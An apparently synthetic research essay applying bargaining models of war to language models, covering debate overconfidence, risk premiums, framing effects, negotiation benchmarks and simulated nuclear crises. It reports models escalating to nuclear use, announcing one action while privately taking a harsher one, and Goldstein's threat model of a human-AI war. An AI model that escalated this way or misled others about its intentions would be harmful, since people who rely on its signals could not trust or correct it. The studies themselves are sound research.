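The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought this kind of disagreement was the usual cause of war. He wrote that a crisis leads to war when "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power." Slantchev and Tarar point out in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that such optimism might come from nationalist fervour, psychological bias or private information, and that most writers who followed Blainey didn't assume leaders were rational.

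Fearon assumed that leaders are rational, which makes it harder to explain why they disagree about who would win. Two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. His explanation is that each government has private information, meaning it knows more than its rival about its own troops and plans.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that private information isn't enough either. Their example is a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other. Neither wins a point if they tie. If either declines to play, nobody wins or pays anything.

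Alice rolls a 4. Against a random roll she is more likely to win than lose, so she is tempted to play. But Bob can make the same calculation, so he will only agree to play with at least a 4, and the best Alice can hope for is a tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Then anyone who agrees to play must have a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should decline too. That leaves only players with a 6, who would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody should play, whatever they roll.

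Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for war. If both sides can see that war is coming, they know they are in one of the situations in which both would choose to fight. Averaged over those situations, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. But each side prefers war only if its average chance of winning exceeds its average share by at least its cost of fighting. Adding these conditions for the two sides would make 1 at least as large as 1 plus their costs, which is impossible.

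The proof assumes that the parties have the same *prior*, meaning the same beliefs before either gets any private information. It also assumes that war happens only if both sides stand firm, so either can choose a settlement instead, and that the terms of the settlement don't depend on which side asks for it. But the parties don't have to be perfectly rational. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies.

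### Whether one side can stop a war

Slantchev and Tarar object mainly to the assumption that either side can choose a settlement, because a state can't always prevent a war once its opponent has decided to attack. They use a standard model in which one side makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights.

Suppose B holds a tenth of the good and wants more. B is either strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.25 chance. B knows which it is, but A doesn't. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong B will accept 0.65 or more and a weak B will accept 0.15 or more. A can offer 0.65 and be sure of peace, keeping 0.35. Or it can offer 0.15, which lets it keep 0.85 if B is weak but leads to war if B is strong. The low offer is better for A if it thinks B is less than about 71 percent likely to be strong.

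Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong. By these definitions, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay had already considered a model like this. They reply that when B rejects the offer, A learns that B is strong, and A would now rather settle. If the two countries had a "hot line", A would call and make a better offer, so war happens only because the rules of the game don't allow the call.

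Slantchev and Tarar give two answers. One is that A may stay optimistic after a rejection if there are more than two kinds of opponent. For example, if B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, A does best to offer 0.15. If B refuses and A can make one final offer, A does best to offer 0.40, which the strongest B would still refuse.

Slantchev and Tarar also show that if A can always prevent war by continuing to talk, it never has to concede anything. B can't fight without A's consent, so its threat of war has no force. B is stuck with its tenth of the good, although it would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar reasonably call this result "substantively silly".

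But their definition of optimism differs from the condition derived at the start of this section. Suppose A thinks there is a 65 percent chance that B is strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.425, while a strong B puts its chance at 0.75. These sum to 1.175, and the excess of 0.175 is less than the costs of 0.2, so both sides would still prefer some divisions to war. But A does best to make the low offer, and a strong B will fight rather than accept it. In this example, war comes from A's gamble on a better deal.

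This is close to the position Fey and Ramsay later took. Slantchev and Tarar prefer models in which either side can start a war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue that mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for war in such models. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as mutual optimism. In the calculations below, we use the condition to check whether any settlement looks acceptable to both sides at their current estimates. It doesn't show whether they would keep those estimates after seeing that the other side was ready to fight.

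### Different starting points

Rational parties could also disagree because they had different priors, even if they shared all their information. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models bargaining during a war in which the advantage shifts step by step. In the model, one of the basic causes of war is that the two nations have different priors about which of them would eventually win.

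Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accept that a model in which the two sides have different priors is mathematically consistent, but they reject the reasons for abandoning a common prior. Smith and Stam (2006) defend their choice to abandon it. Fey and Ramsay (2007) concede that some pairs of different priors can lead to war. They also prove that any game with different priors is strategically equivalent to one in which the parties have a common prior but process their information badly. They prefer the second description because it at least offers a reason for the disagreement.

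This matters for language models because a model may not reason like the ideal Alice. It might overrate its own side at the start, or fail to lower that opinion when it meets an equally confident opponent, and we can test for both errors.

### Ten models bet on themselves

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had language models debate each other and estimate their own chances of winning. The debates covered six policy motions adapted from a school debating championship. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. It could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not its opponent's speech from the current round.

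After each speech, the model privately recorded its reasoning and a "bet" from 0 to 100 representing its chance of winning. Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' bets should add up to roughly 100 if both are well judged.

The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen-Max, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-Chat and a small Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between different models. They also ran 60 in each of three set-ups where a model debated a copy of itself. In all three, they told the model in its prompt that its opponent was equally capable. In one, they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. In another, the debaters could see each other's bets.

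| Set-up | Bet after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates ending with both above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies told the odds are 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies with visible bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

In debates between different models, the average opening bet ranged from about 65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79 for the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models or larger models were better calibrated. They compare the models to American college debaters, who in an earlier study put their own chances of winning at 65 percent on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' did.

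Private information can't explain these averages. Two sensible debaters might both expect to win a particular debate, just as Alice and Bob might both roll a 5. But in other debates both would expect to lose, and the average over all debaters would still be 50. An average of 73 means the models were biased towards their own side. Private information can't explain the increase during the debates either, because reading a good reply should lower a debater's confidence about as much as reading a bad one raises it.

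The debates with visible bets most closely resemble the argument about the dice. Each model could see that its equally capable opponent was also betting on itself, which is a reason to be less confident. Yet the average bet rose by almost 11 points, about as much as when the bets were hidden. These models evidently didn't make the inference that Fey and Ramsay's proof relies on, or made it too weakly to noticeably change their bets.

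### How far to trust the bets

The direction of the bias is more certain than its size, because the bets used to measure confidence may also reflect attitudes to risk. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, to encourage moderation. A bold model might then have bet more than a cautious one that thought it was equally likely to win.

The models' bets also didn't always match their private notes. In the visible-bet debates, when the notes included a numerical estimate, the bet was out of line with it about a fifth of the time. Some of those models may have been bluffing. But in the debates between different models, where bets were private, mismatches were less common (about 9 percent) and the bets were highest.

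The true winner of most of the debates is unknown. Prasad and Nguyen used other language models as judges, but the judges' verdicts often conflicted, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The verdicts also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70 percent of the time. We therefore can't say how overconfident any one debater was, but this doesn't affect the argument based on the sum of the bets.

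The average can also hide differences between models. Copies that had been told the odds opened at 50.0 on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at about 36 and GPT-4o mini at 57. When it wasn't told the odds, Gemini averaged 43 against a copy of itself, so not every model was overconfident in every set-up.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. None is among the nine models in the token benchmark, whose risk premiums the next calculation uses. Newer models follow stated odds more closely in lotteries, but we can't conclude from this that they judge their own chances better when nobody states the odds.

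### Confidence and caution together

Suppose two parties are each as confident as the average model at the start of a debate against a different model. Each puts its chance of winning at 0.73, so their estimates exceed 1 by 0.46. If war costs each party 0.1 of the prize, the combined costs offset 0.20 of this excess. If both are also as cautious as Claude Opus 5 when it chooses for a human, each has a risk premium of 0.076 of the prize, and the two premiums offset another 0.15. An excess of 0.11 remains. Each party still wants about 0.55 of the prize, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

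If the two parties were risk-neutral, the costs of war would have to reach 0.46 in total before they could settle. If war instead destroyed part of the good, it would have to destroy almost a third of it.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other debates between models that couldn't see each other's bets.

| Confidence taken from | Excess over 1 | Range if both are neutral | Range if both are as cautious as Opus 5 |
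|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, opening | 0.46 | none | none |
| Different models, final | 0.67 | none | none |
| Copies, opening | 0.28 | none | 0.07 wide |
| Copies, final | 0.50 | none | none |
| Copies told the odds, opening | 0.00 | 0.20 wide | 0.35 wide |
| Copies told the odds, final | 0.14 | 0.06 wide | 0.21 wide |

The opening bets of identical models are the only row where caution changes whether the two sides can settle. At these costs, two neutral parties can settle as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 0.60. Two parties as cautious as Opus 5 can settle up to about 0.676. The measured caution therefore allows less than 8 percentage points of extra confidence on each side, while the average model in the first row was overconfident by 23 points.

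A larger risk premium would leave room for a settlement. The typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had a premium of 0.14 of the prize for an even chance of 100 dollars. Two people with that premium could barely settle if each put their own chance of winning at 0.73, because the range of settlements both would accept would be 0.02 of the prize wide. With the premium implied by Claude Sonnet 5's choices over millions of dollars, the range would be about 0.22 wide. Whether any settlement remains therefore depends on which lottery we take the premium from, as well as on the bets.

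The premium was also measured on a coin flip, whereas each side in this example thinks it has a 73 percent chance of winning. With the power curve fitted to Opus 5 (r = 0.81), a 73 percent chance of the whole good is worth about 0.68 of it, so the premium falls to about 0.05. The two sides' premiums then total only 0.10, so the shortfall grows from 0.11 to about 0.16. A different curve, or a tendency to underweight fairly high probabilities, would give a different result, and a test at even odds can't distinguish between these possibilities.

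A more basic reason to treat the calculation as an illustration is that a debate differs from a war. The models had to argue for the side they were given, and a model that has just written a persuasive speech may be inclined to rate it highly. They couldn't settle, and losing had no consequences for them. A model advising a government could check its confidence against maps, intelligence reports and perhaps a record of earlier battles. But it might also have to write at length in favour of its own side's plans, which would be uncomfortably similar to a debate.

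### What might bring the estimates closer

Two AI systems trained on much the same data might start with similar priors, which would remove one possible source of disagreement. But shared training can also give them the same bias. If each has learned to favour its own side, that bias will make them disagree about who would win.

The debates between copies are some evidence for this. A copy has the same training data, abilities and habits of reasoning as its opponent, which helped but fell far short of solving the problem. Opening bets between copies averaged 64, about 9 points lower than between different models, and rose just as quickly.

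Telling the models the odds worked much better. It removed the opening bias on average, and no debate ended with both debaters above 75. Prasad and Nguyen also tried prompts that told a model to consider why its opponent could win. With the best of these, the average bet still started high, at 67, but rose only 3 points, to 70. Telling a model that its opponent was a highly skilled debater also limited the rise, to just under 7 points, but didn't lower the opening bet.

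In a real dispute, nobody can announce the true odds, but the parties could estimate them together by simulating the conflict many times and agreeing to use the result. This would work best if they trusted the simulation and entered their real capabilities. A party that relied on surprise would have a reason to leave some of them out, and its opponent would know that. Each side might then start from the simulated odds and privately adjust them in its own favour.

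Inspecting each other's weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) would remove some of the secrecy. A side with a copy of its opponent's model could test it against its own. But the outcome of a conflict would also depend on hardware, allies and access to other systems, which the weights don't reveal. Inspection could also change the odds by exposing weaknesses that the other side might exploit.

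Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that anyone could measure the odds in a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power, and thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory. Researchers can't read an AI system's plans from its internal workings, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. The fighting might be mostly digital, between parties with very different weaknesses and decision speeds, and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

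Two parties that know nothing about the odds might both say 50 percent and agree, so difficulty in measuring the odds doesn't by itself produce mutual optimism. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody has a good estimate to compare it with. Goldstein cites Fey and Ramsay in explaining how overestimating one's chances can lead to war, although their paper argues that rational parties would correct such estimates before fighting.

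Only part of Goldstein's argument carries over to a conflict between two AI systems. They might have similar weaknesses, think at similar speeds and analyse evidence in the same way, but they would still have no record of earlier wars, and test scores would predict the outcome no better. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and AI systems that analyse information as humans do. The debates between copies support the first recommendation more than the second. The copies analysed information in exactly the same way, yet on average each expected to beat the other until the prompt gave them the odds.

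## Whether lottery measurements predict behaviour in crises and negotiations

We took Claude Opus 5's risk premium from a coin flip for 20 tokens and applied it to a war to work out which settlements two copies of the model would accept. This assumes that a model treats a chance of winning a war the way it treats a chance of winning tokens. Political scientists have the same problem with people, whose choices between gambles are much easier to observe than their choices in a war.

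### Risk aversion and giving up

Kertzer (2017), in *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, studied why some people persist with a war while others want to leave at the first sign of trouble. He asked 317 participants whether they would intervene militarily in a crisis, and recorded how long they would continue before withdrawing. He varied the casualties, the anticipated costs and the damage to the country's reputation.

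Kertzer measured each participant's attitude to risk separately. In *Resolve in international politics* (2019), a talk on his wider research, he describes measuring such traits outside politics. This avoids inferring a trait from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A lottery test of a language model has the same advantage.

If people withdraw because they dislike the gamble of war, the most risk-averse should withdraw first. The results were less simple. In the appendix to *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, Kertzer estimates how each trait affects the chance that a participant who hasn't yet withdrawn will do so at any given moment. A participant with a risk-aversion score of a has that chance multiplied by

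exp(2.648a − 2.623a²).

This is about 1.95 at a score of 0.5 but close to 1 at scores of 0 and 1. If the scores run from 0 to 1, participants with middle scores gave up soonest, and the most cautious persisted about as long as the boldest.

The evidence for this curve is moderate. The estimates come from 289 participants, and the two coefficients are only about 1.8 and 2.3 standard errors from zero. When Kertzer also accounted for party, age, race and field of study, the chance at the peak fell to about 1.5 times the chance at a score of zero. Party identification had a larger effect, multiplying the chance by about 3.7.

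So measured risk attitudes may help to predict how people behave in an imagined war, but a bargaining model in which more caution always means earlier concessions would be wrong about the most cautious participants. They may have thought withdrawing was a gamble too. Kertzer concludes more generally that resolve depends on a person's traits and situation together.

In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied pairs of rival powers from 1816 to 1975. Their dataset, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975*, covers nine states, including Great Britain and China. They estimated how the structure of the international system affected the chance that one rival would start a militarised dispute with another, and found that the effect depended on the decision-makers' willingness to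 take risks. Arms races, shifts in power and earlier disputes also had significant effects.

Researchers can't test past leaders such as Bismarck with lotteries, so they have to infer a government's attitude to risk from other evidence. If that evidence is the government's foreign policy, using the attitude to explain the policy can become circular. Risk aversion is also hard to define for anything but money, because we can't average alliances or prestige to get an expected value. With language models, we can avoid the circularity by giving the same model thousands of lotteries and thousands of simulated crises, but risk aversion is still hard to define for outcomes other than money.

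### When every outcome is a loss

People also don't seem to have a single attitude to risk. In *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) review experiments on prospect theory in which people avoided risk when they stood to gain but accepted it when they stood to lose. They cite an account of why Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973, in which he judged Egypt's position against the time when it held the Sinai. By that measure Egypt was already losing, so he accepted more risk than he otherwise might have. Israeli leaders misjudged him and were caught off guard.

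The bargaining model shows how much a reference point could matter. Suppose A thinks the whole disputed good is rightfully its own, so it counts any smaller share as a loss. We can give A the power curve fitted to Opus 5's caution (r = 0.81) but apply it to losses, so that losing a share y has a value of −y^0.81. With even odds and a cost of 0.1, war has a value of 0.5 × (−1) − 0.1, or −0.6. A settlement that gives A a share x means a loss of 1 − x, so A prefers it to war only if

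(1 − x)^0.81 < 0.6.

A therefore needs about 0.47 of the good. It would have accepted 0.32 if it had counted its share as a gain, or 0.40 if it were risk-neutral. If B also thinks the whole good is its own, the bargaining range is only about 0.06 wide, compared with 0.36 when both count their shares as gains, even though the odds, costs and exponent are the same. This calculation assumes that the curve for losses mirrors the one for gains, which nobody has established for Opus 5.

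Fairness can also set the reference point. Gottfried and Trager's *A Preference for War* reports a survey experiment on how compromise, war and a foreign leader's rhetoric affect a president's approval. In some conflicts, a president seeking to maximise approval would prefer an equal division and be risk-acceptant over smaller shares. Aggressive rhetoric from the foreign leader raised the approval the president could expect from war and made compromise less valuable.

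*Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) similarly assumes that the weaker side in a negotiation has convex utility over outcomes that leave it worse off than the other side. When talks stall, that side can escalate to a costly random draw, and it might do so even if it is cautious with money.

### Gain and loss frames in language models

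In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether language models respond to gains and losses in this way. He used GPT-4o, o3 (a reasoning model from OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50 percent chance of 1 point, and a 25 percent chance of 2 points. The points represented an advantage to win in the gain version and further damage to prevent in the loss version.

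The options had equal expected values. Payne scored the safest option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. He then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference means the models took more risk when facing a loss. The last column below averages his results for the five models.

| Scenario | Safest option, gain version | Safest option, loss version | Average difference |
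|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | +1.67 |
| Career move | 41.6% | 87.2% | −0.51 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −0.03 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | +0.32 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | +0.43 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | +0.19 |
| Trade-route dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% | −0.04 |

In the border dispute, the models chose the safest option, negotiation, about two-thirds of the time in the gain version and a quarter of the time in the loss version, where they mostly switched to the middle option, matching the other side's move. All five models shifted in the same direction in both this dispute and the maritime crisis. They chose the riskiest option, escalation, only once in 720 decisions across the three English-language geopolitical scenarios.

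Payne claims in his abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but his figures don't support this as a general rule. The largest effect by far was in the championship game, which he counts as civilian. The average difference is +0.38 for the three civilian scenarios and +0.22 for the four geopolitical ones. The claim holds when the border dispute or the maritime crisis is compared with the business merger. But the trade dispute between states showed almost no framing effect, so a military or political setting isn't enough to produce one.

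The championship result may not show a change in risk attitude. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the prompt warns that defeat is inevitable without an effective response. A coach who is behind has good reason to attack, because holding the deficit at 15 still loses the game. The expected points are the same in both versions, but they affect the chance of winning the title quite differently.

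Equal expected values also limit what we can learn from the crises. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer any of the three options, so a very slight preference could decide its choice. The shift from negotiating to matching shows the direction of the effect, but we cannot use it to calculate a risk premium for the reservation share formula. Labels such as "negotiate" and "escalate" may also attract or repel a model for reasons unrelated to risk.

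GPT-4o and o3 both showed a statistically reliable framing effect in Payne's border dispute, but the effect disappeared in a control experiment where he gave them similar choices in mathematical notation, without a story. A lottery test with bare numbers would therefore have missed an effect that appeared when the same models read about a crisis. Calculating expected values didn't seem to make the models less susceptible to framing. Across the scenarios, how often they did so had no significant correlation with how strongly the frame affected them.

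### Twenty-one nuclear crises

A single choice does not show how a model responds to an opponent. In a later study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

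On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a full nuclear exchange. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the affected side.

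At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games. Nuclear use was less common but still frequent. The percentages below are based on each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
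|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice because the accident rule made its choices more extreme, though it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

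No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating action any of them chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. The lack of concessions matters because, in Fearon's model, peace depends on one side accepting less than it wants.

Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated concessions as damaging to their reputation whatever the circumstances. The rules may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a model playing to win had little to gain from compromise. In the bargaining model of war, by contrast, even the winner suffers losses from fighting.

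The deadline games are hard to interpret for a related reason. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This looks like the risk acceptance that prospect theory predicts for a losing party, but a risk-averse party might do the same if defeat were certain and would leave it with nothing. Even a small chance of a better result is then worth taking, unless the attempt itself does it further harm. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

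Errors of judgement mattered too. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression. In a deadline game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini twice mentioned GPT-5.2's record of backing down just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Like the debaters who bet on themselves, these models could choose badly because they misjudged their chances, whatever their attitude to risk.

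The models also differed in how often they did what they announced. Gemini did so only half the time overall. Claude did so 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually did more than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude's announcements at low stakes would therefore be likely to underestimate its actions in a nuclear crisis.

None of these differences measures risk attitude. Payne's ladder assigns 450 points to the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 to full nuclear war, but the researcher used those values for analysis and the models never saw them. Escalation can also be the cautious choice for a leader who thinks an attack is coming. The prompts described the leadership style of one of the two states as risk-tolerant, so a model in that role may have been following its character description.

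### How randomness affects escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how far simple changes to the setup could reduce escalation. They built on a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had copies of one model play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Elbaum and Panter report that all the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The base version of GPT-4, the only model without RLHF, escalated most. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

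In their own experiment, Elbaum and Panter ran each setup ten times with a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Setup | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
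| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce a model's average score without changing which action it is most likely to choose in a given situation. Suppose a model chooses between a harmless action that scores 0 and a nuclear strike that scores 60, and has a 1 percent chance of choosing the strike at a temperature of 1. Its average score is 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the softmax formula squares the odds of a strike, so they fall from 1:99 to 1:9,801, and the average drops to about 0.006.

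Some of the escalation in these simulations may therefore come from rare random choices, which matter more on a scale that goes up to 60 but down only to −2. Researchers comparing escalation scores with lottery choices would have to use the same temperature in both tests. Otherwise, a noisier model could look more aggressive without being less risk-averse.

The de-escalation prompt worked better than either change in temperature, and it added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The average score still rose during the simulation, but by the last day it was 42 percent lower than in the original setup. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. They tested only one small model, which is a narrow basis for that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. The result suggests that a lottery measurement taken under one set of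 instructions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a crisis under different instructions.

### Negotiating a contract with private information

Failing to agree in a commercial negotiation loses money rather than lives, and researchers can compare the models' behaviour with an exact theoretical solution. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer had private information about demand, so the seller couldn't tell how much the goods were worth to the buyer.

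The benchmark was a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, a solution in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's offers. The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Liang and Xu estimate that this delay cost 21–34 percent of the largest joint profit available, depending on how patient the parties were.

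This looks much more peaceful than Fearon's game, where private information about costs led to war in more than a third of cases in our example. The difference may have little to do with the models. Fearon's game ends after one demand, but a buyer and a seller who reject an offer can usually make another, so private information can delay a deal without preventing it. Neither the buyer nor the seller can improve their position by attacking the other.

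In 19.2 percent of cases, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party, a mistake that the bargaining model rules out. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent of cases, and the most capable models never did. If a model sometimes agrees to less than it would get by walking away, we can't predict its decisions even from an accurate measure of its risk premium.

How the parties divided the profit depended strongly on which company made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. A more risk-averse bargainer usually gets worse terms, but since the same model played both sides, a difference in risk aversion could explain the uneven splits only if the model was more cautious in one role than in the other.

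The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told the models how patient each side was, and these numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that was explained by the experimental conditions. When they allowed only numerical offers, without conversation, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. A company trying to predict what terms its agent would get might learn more by checking those settings than by testing the agent with lotteries. Liang and Xu didn't measure the models' risk attitudes, so we can't directly compare how well the settings and the lotteries predict the terms.

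### Why comparing separate studies isn't enough

None of these studies measures a model's certainty equivalent and then puts the same model in a crisis or a negotiation. Payne comes closest with GPT-4o and o3, but his mathematical control tests whether the frame matters without a story. He doesn't estimate a risk premium and use it to predict what a model does in a crisis.

A few models have been tested on both gambles and crises, in separate studies. Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both followed expected value closely in small gambles, including ones with losses. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline but acted drastically when there was one, while Gemini was unpredictable throughout. The two models therefore behaved very differently in a simulated crisis, even though their choices in gambles were almost alike.

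This is a reason not to rely on lotteries alone, but it doesn't prove that risk attitudes are irrelevant. Two risk-neutral leaders can behave differently because they estimate the odds differently or want different things. The prompts also differed, with one study asking for choices about small sums of money and the other asking the model to play a head of state.

Other comparisons between studies could mislead us in either direction. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 (8B) was among the more risk-averse of their twelve models when choosing portfolios. Elbaum and Panter cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 of the same size escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, these results are weak evidence that financial caution goes with political aggression, because Llama became almost risk-neutral when Buchanan and Foster reworded the portfolio question, and they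 didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assigned country also affected results in the crisis study, where models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because with enough models and tests to choose from, we could find a pair of results to support almost any theory. Qwen3-8B always took the sure amount when a plain coin flip for dollars might pay nothing, and Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller in Liang and Xu's negotiations between companies, keeping only 27 percent of the profit. Together these results would fit the theory that caution leads to worse terms, but they come from different Qwen models, and Qwen did well as a buyer when it negotiated with itself.

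### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would give the same model version both lotteries and disputes, at the same temperature and with the same amount of reasoning. Each question would come in a new conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. This is an advantage over experiments on people, who remember what they chose.

The researchers could first offer the coin flip for 20 tokens and find each model's certainty equivalent. They could then present a dispute over a good worth 20 tokens, with even odds of winning and a stated cost of fighting of 2 tokens. If attitudes carry over, a model that values the flip at 8 tokens should accept a settlement of just over 6, and a model that values it at 10 should refuse anything below 8. Offering settlements from 2 to 12 tokens in small steps would show where each model switches from fighting to settling.

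Researchers could next present the same dispute as a border crisis with identical odds and costs. If a model accepts 6 tokens but demands 8 square kilometres out of 20, the story has changed its behaviour. Each story and each lottery would need a gain version and a loss version. Researchers should also repeat the lotteries while the model is playing the leader. If its certainty equivalent changes with the role, they should not use the measurement taken outside the role.

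In a third stage, the prompt would describe the two armies without giving the odds. The model would privately estimate its chance of winning before it considered an offer. This would let the researchers separate the model's confidence in winning from its caution, which no count of wars or nuclear strikes can do. They would have to ask for the estimate in only some conversations, because stating a number might change the decision.

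The test also has to distinguish risk aversion from a general reluctance to cause harm. A model trained to be harmless may accept a bad settlement to avoid violence, which would look like risk aversion. The two can be told apart when keeping the peace is the riskier choice. In the earlier example where A could secure part of the good by striking first, greater risk aversion made A *more* willing to strike. If the models that are most cautious with tokens settle sooner in an ordinary dispute but strike sooner when waiting is risky, their attitude to risk probably does carry over. If they are the most peaceful in both situations, an aversion to violence is the better explanation.

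Finished models from different companies differ in many ways besides risk attitude, so comparing them would make it hard to tell whether risk attitude explains differences in their behaviour. The comparison would also require many models. With ten models, a correlation between lottery choices and settlements has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and with thirty it has to exceed about 0.36. Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't add models to the comparison.

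Researchers could get around this by changing the attitude themselves. They could train several copies of one open-weight model to value the token flip at 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens, using methods that Zhang et al. and Dhoot et al. have already tried. Other copies would get the same amount of training on questions unrelated to risk. If the theory is right, the copies trained on the flip should then need 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, respectively, to settle the dispute, without any training on disputes. Ideally, researchers would train each version several times, since a single training run may have side effects of its own.

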